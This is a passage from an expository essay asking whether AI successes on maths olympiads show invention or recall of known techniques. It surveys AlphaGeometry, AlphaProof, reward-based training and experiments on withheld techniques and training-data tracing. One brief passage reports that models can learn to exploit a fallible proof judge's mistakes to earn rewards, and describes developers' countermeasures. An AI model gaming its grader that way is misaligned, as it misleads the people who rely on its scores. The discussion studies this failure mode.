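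All four models in the table did better on the construction problems than on the proof-only ones, which doesn't support the simpler idea that models can write proofs but can't invent objects. But a construction task may require only one example of a fixed size. The tiling task, for instance, requires an arrangement on a 25 × 25 grid, which a solver might find by trial and error without understanding the general pattern. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the problems by topic instead, the four models did worst on problems about whether an object exists and how to build it, and best on counting and graph theory, where a solver can more often start from a standard setup.

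The types of error are more relevant to the question of recall. Of the proofs that fell short of full marks, 41.2% lacked the central idea of the solution, and 20.0% proved or optimised the wrong thing. False lemmas, faulty inductions, unjustified leaps and missing cases together made up 25.5%. Most failures therefore came from not finding the right approach rather than from carelessness. We would expect this from systems that rely on known methods and get stuck when none fits. But people usually fail at olympiad problems in the same way, and *ComBench* has no human results for comparison.

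GPT-5.5's overall score of 65.4% is far below the 98.2% it got on the 2026 USAMO. Combinatorics may be a real weakness that an exam covering several topics partly hides. Some of the gap may come from the marking, since the AI judge can disagree with human experts and a good construction can fail because it is in the wrong format. The problems were public, so contamination may have raised some scores. The test came before the systems that got full marks in July 2026, so it doesn't show whether they have the same weakness.

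### Human skill is also recall and combination

Bradford considers AI's ability to recognise a known technique notable and useful, and disagrees with people who dismiss its olympiad results because the organisers design the problems for techniques that a keen school student already knows. The same objection would apply to the students. A gold medallist who solves a functional equation by substituting primes is also using a trained method, and few people would say the medallist wasn't reasoning.

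A solver who knows the methods still has to choose among them and apply each to the right object. With thirty techniques, there are 27,000 ways to use three in a row. In Problem 6 from 2025, a contestant could know both the Erdős–Szekeres theorem and the inequality of means and still have no idea that they apply to a problem about tiles. Much of mathematical skill is seeing such connections, and if a system can make them reliably, calling the result "recall" leaves out most of what it did.

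Bradford finds that AI solutions often take unexpected and sometimes roundabout approaches, and are occasionally very good. He once made up a problem and solved it in about forty minutes. GPT-6 then found a much cleaner solution by a different approach in about three minutes. The problem was new, so the model couldn't have copied its solution, but its approach may still be a standard one that Bradford hadn't thought of. He describes AI in general as a more efficient way of routing existing knowledge. An unexpected solution can also be inelegant, like the long case-by-case proof that AlphaProof gave for Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO.

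These replies convincingly answer the claim that recalling a technique isn't reasoning at all, but they do less to show that a score means the same for a machine as for a student. A student knows a limited number of methods and often has to work out the missing step, while a model may have seen that step in a paper that no contestant has read. The same proof is therefore better evidence of invention when it comes from the student. AI systems' solutions to open problems in 2026 are stronger evidence of invention by a machine than olympiad proofs are.

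## A closed domain where every answer can be checked

Knowing many techniques helps most when a solver can try them quickly and tell which ones worked. Olympiad problems make this unusually easy, and several features that make them fair to students also make them convenient for machines.

The statement of an IMO problem is a few sentences long and contains everything the solver needs to know, so a program has nothing to measure, look up or ask about before it starts. None of the conditions are false and few are irrelevant, so a condition the solver hasn't used yet is a clue about what to try next.

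The solver also knows that a fairly short solution exists. A contestant doesn't have to wonder whether the statement is false, as a mathematician does after a month of failing to prove a conjecture. Neither does a developer deciding whether to let a program run for another day.

In the online discussion following Wieser's *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard argued that olympiad contestants need only "a small and well-defined list of techniques", and no calculus or group theory. A short list leaves a search program with far fewer combinations to try.

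Finally, the result can be checked. A search program can use the check to determine when to stop and which attempt to keep. During training, the check provides a reward, so a system can learn from problems without being shown their solutions.

Buzzard admitted that his kind of objection is hard to refute. If a system proved a known theorem, he could say it had probably seen the proof, and if it solved a new contest problem, he could say it had probably seen the techniques. "So clearly I'll never be happy!" he wrote. One way to test the objection is to see how well a program does when it exploits these features and has very little else to rely on, as researchers have done for geometry.

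### How a theorem becomes algebra

A well-known theorem states that if AB is a diameter of a circle and C is another point on the circle, the angle at C is a right angle. The usual proof draws a line from the centre to C and compares the angles of the two triangles this creates. With coordinates, nobody has to think of the extra line. Let A = (−1,0), B = (1,0) and C = (x,y). The hypothesis that C lies on the circle is

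x² + y² − 1 = 0.

To get from C to A, one moves by (−1 − x, −y), and to get from C to B, by (1 − x, −y). The two directions are perpendicular if multiplying the matching parts and adding the results gives zero:

(−1 − x)(1 − x) + (−y)(−y) = x² + y² − 1 = 0.

The conclusion is the same equation as the hypothesis, which proves the theorem.

Harder theorems have several hypotheses, and the conclusion rarely matches any of them as closely as it does in the example. Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wenjun published in 1978, rearranges the hypotheses so that the program can eliminate one coordinate at a time. It then divides the conclusion by each rearranged hypothesis in turn. If the remainder is zero, the theorem is true except perhaps in degenerate cases, which the method also identifies. In the example, one such case is C = A, where the equation holds but there is no angle to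 measure. The procedure is mechanical, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory.

### Geometry with and without a neural network

AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of the system that solved the 2024 geometry problem, works more like a student. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a loop with three steps:

1. A deduction program applies fixed rules to the figure and records every new fact it can derive. It also turns facts about angles, lengths and ratios into equations and combines them.
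2. If the desired conclusion is among the facts, the program stops.
3. Otherwise, a language model proposes an auxiliary point, meaning one that the problem doesn't mention, and the deduction program tries again with the larger figure.

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model might add the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry needed three added points for Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO.

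Trinh and colleagues trained the language model without human proofs. They generated random figures, had the deduction program derive what it could, and extracted 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9% of the proofs used auxiliary points. Generating training data this way is possible only because a program can verify each theorem without human help.

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards. They could express 75% of the contest's geometry problems in the system's language, not counting combinatorial geometry, and they also left out geometric inequalities. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30. The average gold medallist would have solved about 25.9 and the average contestant 15.2.

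Other researchers then tried to match AlphaGeometry without a neural network. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran Wu's method on a laptop. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, built HAGeo, which replaces AlphaGeometry's language model with simple rules for choosing points. HAGeo calculates the figure's coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint falling on an existing circle. All the methods in the table except AlphaGeometry work without a neural network.

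| Method | Tested by | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | Trinh and colleagues | 10 |
| Deduction program | Trinh and colleagues | 14 |
| Wu's method | Sinha and colleagues | 15 |
| Deduction program with points from human-designed rules | Trinh and colleagues | 18 |
| Wu's method and deduction program | Sinha and colleagues | 21 |
| Faster deduction program | Duan and colleagues | 15 |
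| Faster deduction program with random points | Duan and colleagues | 25 |
| HAGeo | Duan and colleagues | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry | Trinh and colleagues | 25 |

Wu's method solved 15 problems, 14 of them within five seconds each. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15, so the two systems together could solve 27. Even adding points at random, up to thousands of times per problem, was enough to match AlphaGeometry's score. This worked partly because Duan's team had made the deduction program about 20 times faster.

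Duan and colleagues also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, for Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO. One step assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it. Automatic checking is only as reliable as the program that does it. Duan's team had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

These results are strong evidence that a medal-level score in geometry doesn't require general reasoning, or even a system that learns. Epoch AI similarly argued before the 2025 contest that geometry is too constrained to reveal much about AI in general. Sinha and colleagues compare IMO geometry to a chess endgame, where a player has few choices.

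People did build a good deal of their own insight into these programs, though, through Wu's theory, the deduction rules and the idea that coincidences make useful points. The approach also worked much less well on harder problems. Duan and colleagues assembled 409 olympiad geometry problems with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics platform. With up to 8,192 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 92.5% of the easiest group but only two of the 22 hardest. Choosing points at random solved 79.5% of the easiest group and none of the hardest.

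Google DeepMind's later work suggests that learning helps on a wider range of problems. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version. It solved Problem 4 of the 2024 contest within 19 seconds of receiving the translated problem.

### AlphaProof's game against Lean

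No general procedure like Wu's is practical for olympiad problems in algebra, number theory or combinatorics. AlphaProof, which handled these subjects in 2024, had to learn how to search for proofs. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. The position is a list of known facts and claims still to be proved. A move is a Lean command, which might apply a theorem or split a claim into two cases. The player loses one point per move, so shorter proofs score better, and wins when Lean accepts the proof. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how many more the proof will take. A search program uses these suggestions and estimates to choose which sequences of moves to explore, as Google DeepMind's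 AlphaZero did in chess and Go.

The network first trained on code, mathematical text and about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. For the main stage of training, a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, including several versions of the same problem. The translations were often wrong. In a test on 50 IMO problems, the final translator succeeded 60% of the time. But AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem, because it was still a precise statement. Lean confirmed each success, and the network learned from it.

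For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. Gemini produced hundreds of thousands of these, such as simpler versions, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trained on them while continuing to attempt the original. On past IMO problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with a search that used 12 hours of processor time per problem. Training on variants raised this to 58.3% but took an average of 500 processor-days per problem.

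Four of the five problems that AlphaProof attempted in 2024 required an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, each after days of training on variants of the problem.

AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2 contains a real idea. The problem asks when the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n, and the trick is to consider remainders on division by ab + 1. According to Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, a blog post from before the 2025 contest, AlphaProof used the trick much as the best official solution did. But in the discussion with Wieser, Floris van Doorn pointed out an oddity in its Lean code, which starts an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, and then proves everything in the base case. The induction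 is unnecessary but valid, so Lean accepted it.

### The long proof of Problem 6

Problem 6 was the hardest on the 2024 paper, and only five contestants solved it. As set out in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024), it concerns functions f that turn rational numbers into rational numbers and satisfy at least one of these equations for every x and y:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

and the same equation with x and y exchanged, f(y + f(x)) = f(y) + x.

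Contestants had to find the greatest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single function of this kind. The answer is 2. A person would normally begin by proving general facts about f:

1. Setting x = y makes the two equations identical, so f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x) for every x.
2. Suppose f(a) and f(b) both equal k. By the first step, f(a + k) = a + k and f(b + k) = b + k. Setting x = a and y = b gives either f(a + k) = b + k or f(b + k) = a + k. In both cases a = b, so f never takes the same value twice.
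3. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so f(0) = 0.
4. Setting y = −f(x) now gives f(−f(x)) = −x, whichever equation holds.

Much work remains, but each fact makes the next one easier to prove. AlphaProof instead applied the original condition over and over to particular combinations of numbers and dealt with the very long list of resulting cases one by one. As far as Lemmata could tell, it did not build up general facts. Epoch AI noted that the organisers' marking guide has seven solutions to the problem, none resembling AlphaProof's, and thought that most mathematicians would regard this kind of reasoning as a dead end for interesting problems.

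Lemmata suggested that the training itself may favour laborious proofs. If the reward depends on correctness and a laborious proof is easier to find, a system won't learn to look for a more illuminating one.

A full solution also has to include a function for which two different values occur, and checking cases doesn't supply one. One such function is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. Here f(r) + f(−r) is 0 if r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who marked the solutions, was very impressed that the program could find "a non-obvious construction like this", according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The company did not say which construction he meant.

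### Two problems that resisted the method

AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. In one of them, Problem 3, a sequence starts with any finite list of positive whole numbers, and each later term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, the sequence is 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1 and so on. Contestants had to prove that the odd-numbered terms, the even-numbered terms, or both eventually form a repeating pattern.

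Lemmata describes a human solution to Problem 3 with six main steps, and notes that every solution its author had seen used an invented bookkeeping system, usually a diagram. The problem has no obvious first move, unlike Problem 6, where a solver can always substitute something into the equations. Google DeepMind let AlphaProof run on Problem 3 for an extra day, hoping for a single point, but it made no progress.

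The other was Problem 5, about the snail and the hidden monsters. Lemmata reports that people on the team needed over a day just to express it in Lean. A contestant easily understands what a strategy for the snail is, but in Lean somebody has to define it as a rule that takes everything the snail has learned and returns its next path. They also have to define what it means for the rule to succeed against every arrangement of monsters. A program could simulate some games to get ideas, but Wieser pointed out that simulation is a proof only if it covers every possible play by the opponent.

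AlphaProof was also weakest at combinatorics in the larger tests. After training on variants, it solved 75.7% of past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The translator was worst at combinatorics too, succeeding on 33.3% of the IMO problems in its test, so AlphaProof probably had fewer good combinatorics problems to practice on. Its failures may therefore reflect a shortage of suitable training as well as a lack of creativity.

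Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems use a known, fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematicians often have to create new ones. Fixed rules can still allow creativity, though. Go has fixed rules and a definite result, and Lemmata notes that people have called the play of systems trained by reinforcement learning brilliantly creative.

### Training language models with rewards

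General language models write proofs in ordinary prose, which Lean cannot check, so the simplest verifiable rewards for them come from problems with short answers. In a common training method, each attempt scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the average for that problem.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve only some of the time, and decades of contests have produced a large supply.

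Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, published a recipe that begins with this kind of reward. It took a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters, to a gold-medal score in four stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model, later named SU-01, trained on about 338,000 examples written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Besides solutions, they included checks of solutions and corrections. The mathematics problems came from sources such as Art of Problem Solving, Evan Chen's teaching materials and contest training books.
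2. **Rewards for answers.** The model practised on 8,967 problems with answers that software, or failing that another model, could check.
3. **Rewards for proofs.** The team added 16,287 problems that mostly needed proofs, and a different model judged whether each whole argument was correct. Failed proofs became exercises in finding and repairing mistakes. The team also saved rare successes on hard problems so that the model could learn from them again.
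4. **A scaffold.** When solving contest problems, the finished model used a loop of checking and revision based on Huang and Yang's.

The table shows the scores on IMO-Bench after each stage.

| Stage | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Rewards for answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Rewards for proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
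| Scaffold | not reported | 91.0% | 49.5% |

Rewarding only the final answers also improved the proofs, at least in a model already trained on many examples of careful reasoning. Rewards for proofs then helped mainly on the advanced problems. Without the scaffold, SU-01 scored 21 points on the 2025 IMO and 15 on the 2026 USAMO. When it used the scaffold, human experts gave it 35 points on each, which equalled the best human score on the USAMO.

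The model's solutions fit the idea that it does best when it can turn a problem into routine calculation. It solved a USAMO geometry problem with complex numbers, which turned circles, rotations and tangents into algebra, much as coordinates do in the semicircle example. On Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, about covering a grid with tiles, it wrongly assumed that it could rearrange the columns and scored zero.

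### Does the training add new abilities?

Training with verifiable rewards might give a model new abilities or only make it use its existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tried to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems.

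For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model always solves the first and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the original model averages 5% and the trained model 50%. With 100 independent attempts per problem, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model still averages 50%.

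Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and may reduce the range of problems it can solve. If so, a medal that depends on such training is mainly evidence of abilities the model already had, which the training made reliable.

One objection is that many attempts also allow many lucky answers. Someone guessing an AIME answer at random from the 1,000 possibilities would have a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and a model judged the reasoning to be sound. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on recent AIME exams even with many attempts. But luck cannot explain all of the original result,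 because Yue's team checked some of the hard problems by hand and found valid reasoning among the original models' attempts.

Another objection is that the models had not trained for long enough. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer, on mathematics, logic puzzles and other tasks. It learned to solve some tasks that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains tended to be smaller on tasks that the original model already did well.

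AlphaProof provides similar evidence from a setting where a lucky guess doesn't count as a proof. Hubert and colleagues compared versions of the system from different points in its main training. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with a short search, and earlier versions could not match that even with far more searching. This shows that training with rewards can extend what a system can solve in practice, though AlphaProof's training was enormous and ordinary language models may not gain as much.

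The distinction between new and existing abilities also means less as the number of attempts grows. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, including correct proofs it would never write in practice. If training turns a one-in-a-billion success into a regular one, the model has learned something, even though the proof was always possible in principle.

SU-01's results don't show whether rewards alone can extend the range of problems a model solves, because SU-01 was also trained to imitate a stronger model. Yue and colleagues had found that imitation, unlike rewards, could extend that range.

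### Proofs that no program can certify

The closed domain explains the success of AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof better than that of general language models. Before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI gave a system like AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold and thought a language model would probably get bronze or silver. But Google's and OpenAI's language models won gold without formal tools.

NVIDIA's work on its 2026 entry gives an idea of how hard it is to check proofs written in ordinary prose. In one stage of training, about 70% of the worked examples Moshkov and colleagues used taught the model to judge proofs, or to judge verdicts on proofs, rather than to write proofs. They later tested the resulting checkers on 300 mostly difficult proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models as the standard.

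The ordinary version of Nemotron accepted 31.6% of the incorrect proofs, even though a proof had to pass all eight checks. The stricter panel used in the contest accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. When the team required only 14 of the 16 verdicts to be favourable, the panel accepted 17.0% of the incorrect proofs. One false proof passed all 24 checks by the three versions, although a simple counterexample refutes its answer.

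During training, a model may also learn to exploit a fallible judge's mistakes. Li and colleagues replaced attempts that had broken formatting or severe repetition before their judge graded them, so that SU-01 could not earn rewards through such faults. They acknowledge that some reward errors remained.

General models have therefore learned to write olympiad proofs from rewards that were sometimes wrong, so their success depended less on perfect checking than AlphaProof's did. They still had the domain's other advantages, including complete problem statements, guaranteed solutions and a large supply of practice problems. Using the same method in another field would require a judge that is right often enough and many problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

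## Experiments that separate invention from recall

To tell whether a model invented a method or recalled it, researchers need an observation that is likely if the model invented the method and unlikely if it recalled it. To get one, they usually have to control or examine what the model had seen before it solved the problem.

### How far a solution should shift the odds

Suppose someone is unsure whether a model can sometimes devise a method it needs, or can only recall and apply methods from its training. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a new observation:

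new odds = old odds × P(observation if the model can invent) / P(observation if it only recalls)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the observation barely changes the odds, however impressive it looks. The table starts from a 20% chance that the model can invent, or odds of 1 to 4. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Observation | Probability if it can invent | Probability if it only recalls | Likelihood ratio | New chance that it can invent |
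|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a contest problem of a familiar type | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Solves a problem by a method absent from its training | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| Fails on a problem that needs such a method | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 15% |

Solving six familiar problems would raise the chance that a solver can invent to only 26%, even if the six successes were independent. A failure is also weak evidence, because a solver who can invent will often fail to do so.

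The large ratio in the second row depends on knowing that the method was absent from the training data. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it was present, which would make the problem a familiar one. A model that only recalls would then succeed with probability 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1%, or 9.9%, and a model that can invent with probability 36.5%. The ratio falls from 30 to 3.7, and the updated chance that the model can invent falls from 88% to 48%. This doubt is hard to remove without access to the training data.

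### Withholding a technique

One way to make sure that a method is new to a model is to keep it out of the training. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems, then trained models on some kinds of problem and tested them on others. They distinguished three kinds of novelty, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden:

- **Exploratory:** the same method on a harder problem. A model practises counting rectangles in an octagon and has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
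- **Compositional:** two methods that the model practised separately. It learns to find common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, and has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative:** a problem that looks familiar but needs a different approach.

In one transformative example, the practice problem is to count the different five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Adding the cases with one, two and three c's gives 30 + 60 + 40 = 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n, given n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Counting by cases is now unwieldy, but only three of the 3^n possible strings must be excluded, those that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

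The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each kind of novelty. Exploratory results varied by subject. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and by 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. On greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth difficulty level stayed at 3% after training on the first four.

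Training helped less with compositional problems, which combine two practised skills. It raised accuracy on one skill, counting shapes in rotated polygons, by nearly 70 points, from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were around 6 points or less, and accuracy did not improve on those that combined common factors with polynomial roots.

On transformative problems, accuracy often stayed at 0%. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method, which worked on the easier variants. In another setting, about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% afterwards.

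These results show that practice on one type of problem can entrench a habit. They are weaker evidence about invention, because Sun and colleagues withheld the techniques only from the last stage of training. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a textbook method, so Qwen's pretraining data probably included it, and success would not have proved that the model invented it. Sun and colleagues also tested stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, but only on harder versions of the problems and without withholding any techniques.

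A follow-up, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), used problems that pretraining was much less likely to have covered. The team invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game, and wrote new puzzles for it. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each problem. The team then trained the model, first rewarding its programs for each test they passed and later only for passing every test. For about 450 steps after that change, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

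The model had learned a procedure that it could not carry out before, although the puzzles resemble standard exercises about machines that recognise patterns in strings. The recipe did not work on a harder family of puzzles. In a separate experiment on simulating bouncing balls, the trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two practised features, compared with almost none before training. The team suggested that pieces of code are easier to merge than mathematical strategies. The model still solved almost no transformative problems, such as finding a path that repeats perfectly.

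Test problems can also be less new than they look. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) used puzzles in which a chain of operations changes a coloured grid, and held some chains back for testing. An audit then checked whether each held-out chain did the same thing as a practised one, allowing for a rotation, a reflection or a swap of colours. Only 6 of the 212 held-out pairs of operations and 100 of the 300 triples were new. One triple moves everything to the left, turns colour 9 into colour 3, then turns colour 9 into colour 1. The last step does nothing because no 9s are left, so the triple is equivalent to a pair. Such an audit would be far harder in ordinary mathematics, where two methods can be equivalent in much subtler ways.

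Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, avoided these doubts by training tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch. Each had to predict rows of cells containing 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the outcome of one pattern throughout training.

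If the hidden pattern is 111, its outcome is 1, but the three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all lead to 0, so a network that relied on similarity would get it wrong. The network had to predict several steps ahead, and its only clue to the missing outcome was that a mistake on the hidden pattern caused errors in later predictions that did count in training. In a short training run, 8 of 80 networks predicted the missing outcome correctly. With longer training on the patterns that had usually failed, 47 of 60 did.

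This shows that a transformer can learn part of a rule without being shown that part, which rules out the strongest version of the claim that such networks only compare new cases with old ones. But the visible data determined the missing outcome, and Gray leaves open when large language models do anything similar.

No developer appears to have withheld an olympiad technique from all the training of a frontier model. Doing so would require finding every description and use of the technique in an enormous body of text, then retraining the model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a less demanding test for models that are already trained. Researchers would remove a theorem, its paraphrases and the lemmas that lead to it from a model, then ask it for a new proof. They could check the proof's correctness with Lean, but would still need to show that the old proof was no longer stored in the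 model.

### Tracing a solution to its training data

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and look for the training documents that made it more likely. The exact method would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the results. That is impractical for millions of documents, so they estimate the effect with an influence function:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here ∇L describes how training on the document pushes the model's parameters, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the overall training error changes around their current values. The term ∇f describes how changing the parameters affects the log-probability of the answer.

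Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer and searched the top 500.

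For the smaller model, those documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Answers to some of the mathematical steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents but had little influence. Influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included a formula or code for finding a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others.

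This is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the answers, and it comes close to directly observing them recall a technique. A correct proof would be evidence of invention if the documents that most influenced it did not contain its main idea, but that evidence would be conclusive only if the search covered all the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare documents outside their sample could have had more influence, though they think this is unlikely. They also did not include the later fine-tuning in their analysis.

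Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computing as pretraining itself. Outsiders lack the data and parameters of most leading models, so only the developers could attempt it. None appears to have published such a study of an olympiad proof.

Later research has changed the training data and measured the effect, which is better evidence of cause and effect. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) looked at facts that occur exactly once in the data. If 1,000 documents each state one fact, and 200 of those facts occur only once, a standard estimate is that about 20% of further documents would state a fact not found in the first 1,000. A model that reflects this estimate will give some probability to statements it has never seen, both true and false.

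The team trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. The correct answers were newer than the models' original training data. Models consistently made more discoveries when their training sets contained more one-off facts, and greater variety in the data did not explain the effect.

The theory behind the experiment also predicts that a model will make false statements along with its discoveries. If half of the plausible unseen statements are true, it will make one false statement for every discovery, on average. The results may not carry over to mathematics, because a formula or sequence that fits a known format is much closer to the model's training examples than a new method of proof is.

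### Judging a proof without knowing its author

Researchers can compare a finished proof with the literature without access to the model. Epoch AI recommended comparing AI proofs with the guides that the IMO prepares for its markers. It cautioned that a solution missing from the guide is more likely to be uninteresting than to contain an insight everyone missed, because the organisers try hard to find every approach. AlphaProof's long case analysis in 2024 is an example of such an uninteresting solution.

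The opposite mistake is to credit a model with an idea that it took from an obscure source. Problem 3 of the 2025 USAMO is related to Gabriel graphs, a specialist topic that the organisers probably did not expect contestants to know. Epoch AI found that language models recognised the connection, but it did not help them enough to solve the problem. If it had, a judge unfamiliar with the topic might have mistaken the proof for an original one.

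Experts therefore have to judge whether an idea is new and whether it is important to the proof. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends searching papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources available to the system before calling a result new. It also recommends recording the question, the system's settings and any human help before anyone knows the result, which would prevent a developer from choosing the most original-looking proof afterwards.

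Mathematicians may judge a proof's creativity differently if they know a machine wrote it, so a fair test would hide the author. Researchers could mix AI proofs with those of IMO contestants and rewrite them all in a similar style, since pages of coordinate algebra would identify many of the AI proofs. Mathematicians would then identify the main idea of each proof, say whether and where they had seen it before, and rate its originality. At least two would need to judge each proof, because a rating means little if experts disagree about what counts as new.

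If judges in a blind test rated the AI proofs as original as the medallists', that would show that the AI's ideas were as new to the judges as the students' were, but not that they were new to the model, which may have trained on far more mathematics than any judge has read. The test would be easy to run on frontier models because developers often publish their models' proofs. The comparisons by Epoch AI and Lemmata were not blind, and no blind study of originality in frontier models' olympiad proofs appears to have been published.

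### Training on text from the past

Training a model only on text from before a discovery can keep the discovery, and everything later written about it, out of the training data. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rediscovery as a general test of whether AI can produce transformative science.

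Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tested a model trained on text from before 1900. According to a Chinese newspaper report by 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without following the argument. *GPT-1905*, a related model with a later cut-off, has only 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens.

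A larger attempt is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models of this kind could learn from a few examples to program in Python, which was created decades after their cut-off. Given 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model was given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus to a minus to write the function that reverses it. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse operations. The change is small, but the model could hardly have copied it from training text written before Python existed.

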